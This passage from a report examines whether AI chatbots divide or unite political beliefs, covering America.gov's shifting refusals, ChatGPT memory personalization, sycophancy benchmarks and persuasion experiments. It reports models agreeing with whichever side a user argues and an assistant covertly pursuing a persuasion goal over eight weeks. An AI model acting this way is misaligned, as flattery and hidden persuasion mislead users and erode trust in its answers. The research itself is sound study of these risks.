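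While Trump was still speaking, the chatbot began to decline "political questions", including whether he had been impeached. Over the next day and a half, it sometimes answered such questions and sometimes declined. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, tracked its answers through launch day. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, compared results with colleagues around the country the next day. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), repeated one question on both days.

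| Date | Asked by | Subject | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Legum | Whether grocery prices had fallen sharply | Answered: no |
| 29 September, during the launch | Weissert | 2020 election | Answered, then refused |
| 29 September, afternoon | Legum | Grocery prices | Refused |
| 29 September, evening | Legum | Similar questions | Answered |
| 30 September, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | 2020 election, Capitol attack, Obama's birthplace | Refused |
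| 30 September | A colleague of Lotz in Arkansas | 2020 election | Answered: Biden won |
| 30 September | AFP | Fraud in 2020 | Refused |
| 30 September | AFP | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Answered: no |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Lotz | Same three subjects as in the morning | Answered |

Legum states as fact that the administration censored the chatbot. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site, and the General Services Administration didn't immediately answer Lotz's questions about its guardrails. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A question near the edge of "too political" might pass or fail by chance, Gemini and Grok might treat it differently, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours.

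Those explanations could account for people getting different results at the same time, but they fit the timing less well, because refusals appeared on several subjects within hours of the embarrassing answers. A change of instructions seems the most likely cause, though the public evidence doesn't show who made it or why. In these reports, at least, the chatbot stopped answering questions about the president's claims and never endorsed them.

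### The effect of official sources

America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources", so its reliability depends on who edits those sources. In some cases, the sources led it to contradict President Trump. Trump had said that the country was requiring 72 "jabs" for children. According to Legum, the chatbot replied that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives guidance to clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. It also used official statistics to reject his claims about farm bankruptcies and drug prices.

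Health information is more exposed to political control. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News. She notes that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. On the day the chatbot launched, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country.

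One of those agencies, the CDC, had already reversed its message on a settled question: in November 2025 it changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism (Techdirt, *Clown Show*, 2025). An assistant that summarised the new page faithfully would mislead its users, even though the model itself had not changed. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that by August 2026 many pediatricians felt unable to send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and some were writing their own material. A chatbot confined to federal websites can't switch sources as those doctors did. The same Gemini model, searching the whole web, could find the studies that the CDC page now plays down.

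### Can owners move their models at will?

This history fits two explanations. The training text may limit how far an owner can push a model, in which case assistants will stay broadly alike whatever their owners want. Or they may be alike because most large developers currently want to sell one product to everybody, and a change in business or politics could end the similarity.

Grok offers some support for the first reading. Two years after Musk promised to make it neutral, it still scored as liberal on Pew's quiz, and part of its shift was away from the direction he wanted. The July 2025 episode also showed that a crude attempt to steer a model can produce behaviour the owner has to withdraw.

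Arya, which Gab retrained to be conservative, fits both readings. In Brookings' test, it landed in the most right-wing group on Pew's quiz, "faith and flag conservative", and rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. So a small company can move a model across the whole scale. But its answers changed on 42.5 percent of the questions when they were repeated, and in the Post's later test, half of its short written answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The retraining seems to have changed the options Arya picks more than the arguments it writes.

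Particular answers are much easier to change. In February 2025 Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects censored in China, and reported that the new version answered questions the original had avoided. Grok's reply about Western civilisation changed overnight, and America.gov's refusals began during a speech.

The training text therefore seems to limit a model's general outlook but only weakly constrain any single answer. The weak constraint on single answers matters more for shared facts, because someone who asks who won an election reads one answer, not the model's average position. A cleaner test of whether training text limits general outlook would retrain one model toward several political positions with equal effort, then ask each version for free-text answers on issues the retraining left out.

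## Do people with different politics receive different answers?

Disagreement between AI models, however wide, divides the public by party only if Republicans and Democrats see a different mix of answers. This can happen through *sorting*, in which people with different politics choose different assistants, or through *personalization*, in which one assistant answers people differently according to what it knows or infers about them.

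Most chatbot users in the United States use ChatGPT, which limits how much people with different politics can sort themselves into different assistants. ChatGPT's memory of its users moves its political answers towards their side, but only slightly. Answers differ much more when users argue with a model, because most models end up agreeing with whichever side the user takes.

### How many people ask AI about politics

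Estimates of the share of American adults who use AI for election information range from 8 to 40 percent. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University takes the low figure from the Pew Research Center and the high one from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

Much of the gap probably comes from how broad the questions are. The 8 percent in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) covers only chatbots and only that year's elections. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults on 12–18 October, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), so the figure excludes people who began asking in the last two weeks of the campaign. Verasight asked 1,000 adults a broader question. In its *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56 percent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves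 about politics, so up to 44 percent do at least occasionally.

Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots also depend on whether occasional users are counted. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 2 percent of adults often got news from chatbots, 7 percent sometimes did and 16 percent rarely did. The total is 9 percent without the last group and 25 percent with it. The share has since risen, according to Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026). The most useful estimate of the share of people who deliberately ask a chatbot about an election is probably about one in ten. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* puts it at 10 to 15 percent.

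Many more people see AI-written text without asking for it. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77 percent of adults see these summaries at least sometimes, up from 65 percent in Pew's survey a year earlier. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a poll in which 62 percent said they would rely on Google Search to learn about candidates, though nobody knows how many political searches produce a summary. Search summaries reach supporters of both parties, so they may give the two sides more material in common than chatbots do.

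### How much room there is for sorting

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that about half of US adults use chatbots. The detailed results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), show which ones they use:

| Chatbot | Share of US adults who ever use it, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Any chatbot | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% |
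| Copilot | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% |
| Grok | 8% |
| Claude | 6% |
| Character.ai | 3% |

Forty-nine percent of adults said they use a chatbot, 44 percent said they use ChatGPT, and 24 percent said they use Gemini. If they answered consistently, only about 5 percent of adults use a chatbot but not ChatGPT, so roughly nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT. At least 19 percent of adults must use both ChatGPT and Gemini, because those two shares add up to 19 points more than the share who use any chatbot. The shares for the seven products add up to 116 percent, so the average chatbot user uses about 2.4 of them.

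People who use several assistants may not ask each one the same questions. Someone might use Copilot for spreadsheets, ChatGPT for recipes and Grok for politics. That person would count as a ChatGPT user under Pew's question, even though all of their political answers came from Grok.

Of the large assistants, Grok is the most likely to attract a partisan audience. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that, among users who asked for fact-checks on X, Republicans favoured Grok and Democrats favoured Perplexity. But Grok's small audience limits its effect. About 8 percent of Pew's respondents used Grok, and about 46 percent were Republicans or leaned Republican. Even if every Grok user were in that group, only about 17 percent of the group would use it.

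Democrats are also less likely than Republicans to trust AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas the parties had barely differed two years earlier. The question covered the companies as a group, so the results don't show which assistants each party trusts.

Assistants sold as conservative probably have small audiences. Pew didn't ask about Gab's Arya or Truth Social's Truth Search by name, but anyone who uses one of them and not ChatGPT should fall within the same 5 percent of adults, along with everyone who uses only Gemini, Copilot or another product. The tests of Arya and Truth Search also showed that choosing a conservative brand doesn't guarantee conservative answers.

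More people could still come to choose assistants that share their politics, since Brookings notes that users tend to prefer models that agree with them. But switching assistants takes more effort than preferring an agreeable answer in a test, especially for people whose employer or phone maker chose their assistant.

### What ChatGPT's memory changes

ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. To measure how this affects political answers, the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, but the researchers did not share this information with ChatGPT.

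From 31 October to 3 November 2026, a browser extension sent the same questions from each participant's own account. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions on an issue, the effects of tariffs on the country, local election news, and voting advice, such as which Senate candidate in Texas would best suit someone worried mainly about living costs.

The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user has changed. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated all four answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which had used memory. The researchers then calculated

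memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers under the same setting

Suppose two answers under the same setting typically differ by 0.6 points, and an answer with memory typically differs from one without it by 0.7 points. Memory then accounts for only 0.1 points. The actual effect was about that size, at 0.12 standard deviations.

This first measure counts movement in either direction. On a second measure, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If Democrats' answers move that far one way and Republicans' the other, memory creates a gap of 0.20 standard deviations between them, or about 0.17 points on a scale six points wide. If both groups' answers followed bell-shaped distributions that otherwise matched, a randomly chosen Republican's answer would lean more Republican than a randomly chosen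 Democrat's about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if memory had no effect.

The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The effect was largest for questions about news. Only two of the 576 advice answers made outright voting recommendations, both with memory on. One went to a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The judges rated this user's answer 0 without memory and −3 with it.

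An answer that moves towards the user's side can also move towards the centre. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. Memory removed the answer's Democratic slant, but it also widened the difference between what this user and a Democrat might read.

The audit may understate personalization because, even with memory off, the model can often see a user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison answers were not fully anonymous. The fixed questions also left out any slant people put into their own wording. Users can steer an assistant by saying what they want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who told Claude that she wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman.

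### What happens when users argue their side

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, can produce personalization without stored memory, because the conversation reveals what the user thinks. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested this by having another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play users with five political identities, from a progressive activist to a populist right-winger, in three tones (curious, sympathetic and confrontational). It argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming its ideology. The researchers ran the main tests on ChatGPT with GPT-4o and repeated them on Grok.

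They measured three things:

- **Agreement.** The simulated user ended the conversation when it judged that it had convinced the chatbot or never would. A separate measure tracked how closely the two sides' texts matched in meaning.
- **Recommended sources.** Each chatbot suggested news outlets, which Bisbee and colleagues compared with published ratings of media bias.
- **Confidence in facts.** After the debate, the chatbot rated from 0 to 100 how confident people can be that, for example, the 2020 elections were secure. It also answered three factual questions in its own words.

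The chatbots came to agree with the user's starting view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*. That figure probably overstates how much they adapt to the user, because many of the assigned views are compatible. For example, a chatbot could consistently agree with both the mainstream conservative, who argued that vaccines can be beneficial but that mandates need accountability, and the mainstream liberal, who argued that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety.

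The abstract also says that pandering was strongest with extreme and confrontational users. But on the simplest measure, the confrontational user won agreement less often than either of the gentler users in four of the five political groups. That may be because a confrontational user is slower to accept that it has won, but the result makes the claim about tone less certain.

The evidence on news sources is clearer. Grok made 95 percent of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the two conservative users and 81 percent of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal users. Both assistants adapted to the user, but from different starting points, since Grok recommended Fox News to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did. ChatGPT also tailored its restaurant recommendations, giving the most liberal of the five users 39 percent of its recommendations of health-food restaurants,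 when an equal share would have been 20 percent.

Answers to factual questions varied less with the user's politics, and how much they varied depended on the subject. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" to centrist and liberal users more than 85 percent of the time, but to the most conservative user only about 60 to 70 percent of the time. The remaining answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. Grok's explicit denials fell from about 75 to 65 percent. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to practically everyone. Both chatbots gave nearly all users the same main cause of global warming.

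Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit, because the simulated user expressed its politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They therefore also examined 7,674 real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the users' and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 to +1, using pairs of terms such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant". For every point that users' wording moved, ChatGPT's moved by about 0.32 points in the same direction. When the same person changed vocabulary between conversations, the figure was 0.42. So ChatGPT responds to the user's wording, even without information about who the user is. However, repeating someone's term is a weak form of agreement, since people also do it just to show that they are talking about the same thing.

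### Which models give way

GPT-4o is an old model, and a larger comparison shows how much the choice of model matters. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, such as "Abortion should be decriminalized in Brazil". Claude Opus 4.6 played a supporter, an opponent and an undecided user in five-turn conversations.

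The user kept asking for the model's opinion in one version and argued without asking for it in the other. In both versions, the supporter and the opponent stated their views at the start. A judge model then decided which side the model had taken by the end. Nogueira and colleagues called a model sycophantic on a claim if it endorsed the claim when talking to the supporter and rejected it when talking to the opponent.

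| Model | Sycophantic when the user asks | Sycophantic when the user argues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |
| Median of all 13 | 50% | 79% |

According to the paper, arguing triggers sycophancy two to three times as often as asking, but the medians rise by a factor of only about 1.6. Individual verdicts are also noisy, with two identical runs agreeing 79 percent of the time. That noise is far too small to explain the differences between models.

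Sycophancy can hide disagreement between models. If a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty each argue their case with Gemini, Mistral and Llama, all three models will probably end up agreeing with each of them. Both users then see a consensus among assistants, although they have received contradictory answers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely gave in to users, but it didn't always give those on opposite sides the same answer. On about a fifth of the claims, it argued against whichever side the user took. People who disagree then also see different arguments, but ones that challenge their own views.

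Skilled arguing mattered more when a model already had a position. If the model had stayed neutral with the undecided user, the strongest simulated user won it over in 84 percent of conversations and the weakest in 77 percent. If it had taken a side, the figures were 71 and 59 percent. A person who argues less skilfully than Claude Opus could therefore get a model to agree almost as often on topics where it had no settled view.

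Models may also adapt to a user who makes no argument. According to La Banca (2026), researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil found that models with information about a user's political views tend to mirror them. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes the same tendency in long conversations.

### Comparing the two routes

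A rough calculation can put sorting and memory on the same footing. The gap that sorting creates between the parties' average answers is

d × g

where g is the distance between two assistants' answers and d is the difference between the parties in how many people rely on each assistant. If 30 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats relied on Grok and everyone else relied on ChatGPT, d would be 0.20.

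In the Swedish writing tests, GPT and Grok differed by an average of 14 percent of the scale. In the Princeton audit, memory made the answers given to Republicans and Democrats differ by about 3 percent of that audit's scale. For sorting to produce a gap that large, d would have to be about 0.20, as in the example.

Pew's figures suggest that the real difference is smaller. About 16 percent of chatbot users ever use Grok. If chatbot users are evenly split between the parties and two-thirds of Grok's users are Republicans, about 22 percent of Republican chatbot users and 11 percent of Democratic ones use Grok. Not all of them rely on it for politics, so d is at most 0.11. Sorting between these two assistants would therefore divide the parties about half as much as ChatGPT's memory does, and both effects would be small.

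The calculation compares figures from two countries, two kinds of task and two scales, so it gives only a rough size. The Swedish figure also counts differences in any direction, not just between left and right. On particular topics, the choice of assistant can matter far more. Grok and the other models were 1.25 points apart on reporting undocumented migrants, nearly a third of the scale. Two people who asked for a candidate through Convovo's prompt would usually have got ones from opposite parties.

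Arguing with a chatbot could have a much larger effect than either. The median model in Nogueira and colleagues' test gave supporters and opponents opposite verdicts on 79 percent of claims. But nobody has measured how many people debate politics with an assistant for five turns, and those who do probably have firm views already. These answers may reinforce divisions more often than they create them, but testing that would require data on people's beliefs as well as the text of the answers.

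### Could one adaptive assistant divide people more than several fixed ones?

An assistant that adapts its answers to each user's politics could, in principle, divide public understanding more than disagreement among assistants does. If three assistants each give all their users the same answer, the public receives at most three versions. A single assistant that adapts fully could give every user a different one. It would also divide people who never chose a partisan product, because people on opposing sides could use the same assistant and still get different answers.

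Such a division would be harder to notice than a difference between assistants. A journalist can put the same question to Grok and ChatGPT and publish both answers, and a sceptical Grok user can check ChatGPT. But if an assistant adapts to its users, a journalist with a new account sees only the default answer, which may differ from what regular users read. The Princeton researchers had to examine 160 people's accounts to find the difference.

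Today's assistants are far from that extreme, particularly on settled facts. ChatGPT rejected the claim about vaccines whatever the simulated user's politics. If an owner instructed a fixed assistant to endorse the claim, that assistant would divide people on that fact much more than ChatGPT's memory appears to. Several fixed assistants are therefore more dangerous than one adaptive assistant when an owner is willing to distort facts, but less dangerous on questions that leave room for emphasis.

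One way to reduce hidden adaptation is to let users choose the political perspective of an answer. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* presents an experimental web app that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of ideological alternatives, all written by the same Gemini model under different instructions. Users might still pick their own side every time, but they would know that other versions existed.

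Cen, a co-author of an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about elections, suggests instead that assistants begin with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation with the user shape what follows (Fortune, 2025). Starting with a generic answer would limit the effect of memory, but letting the conversation shape later answers carries a risk. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, models that began neutral often moved to the user's side as the conversation went on. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly avoided this, which suggests that developers can train models to discuss politics at length without adopting the user's position.

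## Do AI answers draw people's beliefs together or apart?

Comparing AI models' answers can't show whether they draw people's beliefs together or apart, because people can come to agree after reading different answers or react in opposite ways to the same one. In experiments, a conversation with an AI model often changes people's political views, usually in the direction the researchers told the model to argue. The effects look much smaller in everyday use. On questions of fact, Americans of both parties have mostly accepted corrections, even from a chatbot that leans toward the other party.

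### The argument for convergence

Dylan Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that a new medium can drive people's beliefs about the world apart or bring them together. The printing press drove them apart by letting Protestants spread their ideas more widely than earlier religious dissenters could, and by letting scholars compare texts side by side and notice contradictions. In his view, social media also drives them apart today by giving each user a different selection of claims.

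American network television made people's views more alike. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. With so few competitors, no network gained much by being different, and all three relied on official sources, which kept out some views that deserved coverage.

Matthews expects AI to work more like television, because developers train their models on very similar text and a model answers everyone in much the same way until a user supplies context. His main example is Grok. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had tried to run him over. Grok replied that she hadn't and that the shooting was not justified, which displeased many of the conservatives Musk had drawn to the discussion. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave Matthews similar answers. One case is weak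 evidence, though, and Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on only about half of the posts both checked.

According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams developed the argument in a March 2026 essay, for which he coined the word "technocratising". He argues that social media moved influence from experts to the general public and that AI moves it back. His first reason is commercial. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies hope to profit by putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and that partisan or false answers would undermine that product and expose the companies to legal risk.

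Williams also thinks chatbots are better able to persuade sceptics. According to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*, he reasons that a chatbot explains the evidence politely, has no audience to impress, and can address one person's particular doubts, which no broadcaster can do.

The two arguments support each other, but Williams could be right and Matthews wrong. If only people who already trusted experts listened to chatbots, expert opinion would gain influence while the public's beliefs drifted further apart.

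Both writers have doubts. Matthews calls his theory provisional and worries most about sycophancy, because a chatbot that supports one user's delusions leaves that user with a very different picture of the world from everyone else's. He suspects this happens to a minority of users after long conversations, and that the cost of compensating people who are harmed will push companies to fix the problem. Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mainly on his own use of the models. He also warns that experts are sometimes wrong, so a public that always followed them would share their mistakes. Roper adds that AI can alter the evidence it passes on. Google, for example, has tested rewriting news headlines without the publishers' permission.

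### The Financial Times simulation

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to use data to test whether AI answers draw people's beliefs together. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users, which were also language models. Half of the simulated users had no political background, and the other half had personas built from the beliefs of real Americans. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* reports that he then used YouGov data on partisan preferences for AI platforms to decide which chatbot each simulated user would talk to.

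On average, every chatbot moved its users away from the extremes. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. The pattern held even when the chatbots had information about a user's leanings. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. People who post on social media endorse these theories more often than the general population does.

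The simulation did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. James Rosen-Birch, in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final position with a fixed formula:

final position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Rosen-Birch objects that the 20 percent came from research on models with orders to persuade, and that even this research doesn't support one figure for everybody. A further difficulty is that the formula makes extreme users more moderate whenever the chatbot is less extreme than they are. Suppose that opinions run from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and that one chatbot stands at −2 and another at +2:

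| User | Chatbot's position | User before | User after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | −2 | −8 | −6.8 |
| Far right | +2 | +8 | +6.8 |
| First centrist | −2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Second centrist | +2 | 0 | +0.4 |

The gap between the far-left and far-right users shrinks from 16 points to 13.6, but the two centrists, who began in agreement, end up 0.8 points apart. Assistants with different leanings can therefore bring people at the extremes closer together while dividing people in the middle. Under this formula, any two users move closer together if their chatbots differ less than the users do, and further apart if the chatbots differ more. A figure smaller than 20 percent would shrink both effects without reversing either.

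Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. This is unfair, because Burn-Murdoch checked how the chatbots answered when they had information about a user's politics. But under his formula, even a chatbot that mostly echoes its user counts as a moderating influence if its answer is slightly less extreme. A real person might instead become more confident after hearing an assistant agree. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the chatbots' answers fall within the range of American opinion, but it doesn't show how far people follow them.

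### How far conversations move real people

Burn-Murdoch's formula draws on the largest set of experiments on the subject, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Each of 76,977 people talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade and tested which techniques made them more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made the models as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them as much as 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less.

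The most persuasive techniques worked by adding more information to the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A persuasive chatbot could therefore bring people's opinions closer together while leaving them with fewer true facts in common.

In a related 2025 study, Lin and colleagues tested how AI persuasion affects voters' choices. Vargiu and Nai note in their commentary on the study, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that the models' inaccuracies were uneven, even though the researchers had told them to stay truthful. They warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what the models know. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared AI models with standard campaign advertisements and concluded that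 AI can be a powerful alternative.

All these trials gave the model a side to argue, so they can't show whether AI unites or divides people when it isn't assigned one. A model that can move a conservative to the left can presumably move a liberal further left too, and which of them it talks to depends on who is using it and why.

Other researchers have told chatbots to reduce polarisation. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) report two experiments in which 1,035 US adults chatted with a bot. One bot argued firmly against the participant's view on a divisive subject, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. Another also argued against the participant's view, but acknowledged other positions and asked questions. A third discussed something non-political.

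Participants who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than those who had the non-political chat. Those whose bot listened as well as argued also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, recognised more limits in their own knowledge and were more willing to talk to the other side again.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, recruited 811 Americans who wanted either more or less support for Ukraine than their government was giving. Each participant talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. Walter instructed the model to persuade one group to accept the current level of support, and to make the other group feel validated and more confident in their existing view. On his measure, polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower in the first group than in the second, and the difference persisted a month later.

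That result supports both the convergence thesis and Matthews's worry about sycophancy, because the same model left people with different views depending on whether it was told to moderate or validate their opinions. It also shows that a more moderate view isn't necessarily more accurate. Walter defined the moderate position as the current policy, but no fact about the war makes the existing level of aid correct, and Walter acknowledges that others could dispute the definition.

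Conversation may not have been necessary. In a second experiment, on immigration with 838 people, Walter compared GPT-4o with human persuaders who had a cash incentive and with a written list of the same arguments. All three reduced participants' distance from the middle by about 10 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. Some of that change may be chance, because Walter had no untreated group for comparison and had excluded everyone who started in the middle, and people who first chose the most extreme answer could only stay there or move inwards.

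### Persuasion outside a survey

Participants in these studies had agreed to discuss politics, and many gave their views again minutes later. Everyday use differs in both respects. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues note that few people may be willing to hold long, demanding political conversations.

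*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares stealth persuasion with a conventional version, in which 1,406 people each had one open conversation with a chatbot about either universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) or an unrelated topic. When the chatbot argued against people's view of basic income, their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take a person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

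In the field version, an assistant covertly pursued the same kind of goal over eight weeks, using openings that came up in conversation. After converting support into votes for or against, the researchers estimated that the assistant would change the vote by 1 percentage point, which was not significantly different from zero (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to +3.7 points, based on 2,566 people). Attitudes seem to have moved a little, since a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

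The covert version resembles what an owner could do by adding a political goal to an assistant's standing instructions. The result is reassuring about slow, hidden persuasion on a policy question, though an effect at the upper end of that interval could still decide a close referendum. It provides little evidence about an assistant that gives a false answer to a direct factual question, because people who ask a direct question pay attention to the reply.

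How long such changes last is less clear. The reduction in polarisation in Walter's study was still present after a month, and the small shift in the covert experiment was still present after three weeks. Neither follow-up was long enough to show whether a changed view would last through a whole election campaign.

People may also learn from an assistant without changing their opinions. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) asked participants to research two randomly assigned topics and measured their knowledge before and after, with two other topics for comparison. People who used a chatbot gained as much political knowledge as people who searched the web. This study is more relevant to shared understanding than most of the persuasion trials because participants were looking for information and the chatbot was not being used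 to persuade them. However, equal average gains don't show that the chatbot users all learned the same facts.

### Corrections from the other side's chatbot

Fragmentation becomes more likely if people believe only the assistant that shares their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with 705 Americans, using two fact-checking bots built from the same model, GPT-5.1. One bot searched only left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles. The other had equivalent right-leaning sources and instructions. Participants weren't told that the bots were liberal or conservative, but an introduction listed example sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-leaning bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Most participants recognised the slant.

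Each participant rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a bot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first study, all 412 participants used both bots, each for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust, in points.

| Headline and bot's verdict | Both bots assigned | Participants chose a bot |
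|---|---|---|
| True, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts moved participants' beliefs in the right direction, mostly regardless of the bot's politics. Bots that seemed politically distant from the participant reduced trust in false headlines as much as other bots did. They were less effective than moderate-seeming bots only at raising trust in true headlines that were awkward for the participant's own side.

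When they had a choice, 88.8 percent of the liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2 percent of the conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This sorting by politics did little to divide them on facts, because both bots were usually right. The left-leaning bot labelled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 percent. Conservatives in this second study ended up trusting true headlines slightly less than liberals did.

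That result is encouraging for the convergence thesis, although the study's design helped produce it. He and colleagues told both bots to cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes whenever possible, which gave the two a common source of correct verdicts. An owner who wanted a partisan bot could leave that instruction out.

When a bot wrongly judged a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the bot judged it true. If a bot gave only those two verdicts and the averages held, it would have to judge true headlines correctly about half the time to avoid lowering trust in them. Two bots that made opposite mistakes could move their users' beliefs apart about as much as accurate bots would bring them together.

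People's willingness to listen may also depend on what they have heard about a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation. ChatGPT persuaded them less when they believed it was politically biased. The survey experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand likewise found that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok.

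These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, whose participants had never heard of either bot and had to work out each one's leaning from its sources and answers. People may find a famous brand or an explicit accusation of bias harder to overlook. If so, public quarrels over which assistants are "woke" or right-wing could make the assistants less able to correct false beliefs, even where their answers agree.

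### People who never ask about politics

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) gives reasons to expect little change in either direction. Most people consume little political news and probably will continue to, and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion are hard to produce. AI should therefore mostly reinforce people's existing habits. The main exceptions it identifies are that AI lets groups with few resources produce and monitor material more cheaply, and that governments could build their preferred narratives into the technology.

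Usage figures support the first of those reasons. In a survey of 2,499 adults after the British general election of July 2024, 9 percent said they had used a chatbot for political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 54 percent who had used television, according to the study on political knowledge. American estimates for the 2026 midterms are similar, at roughly one in ten.

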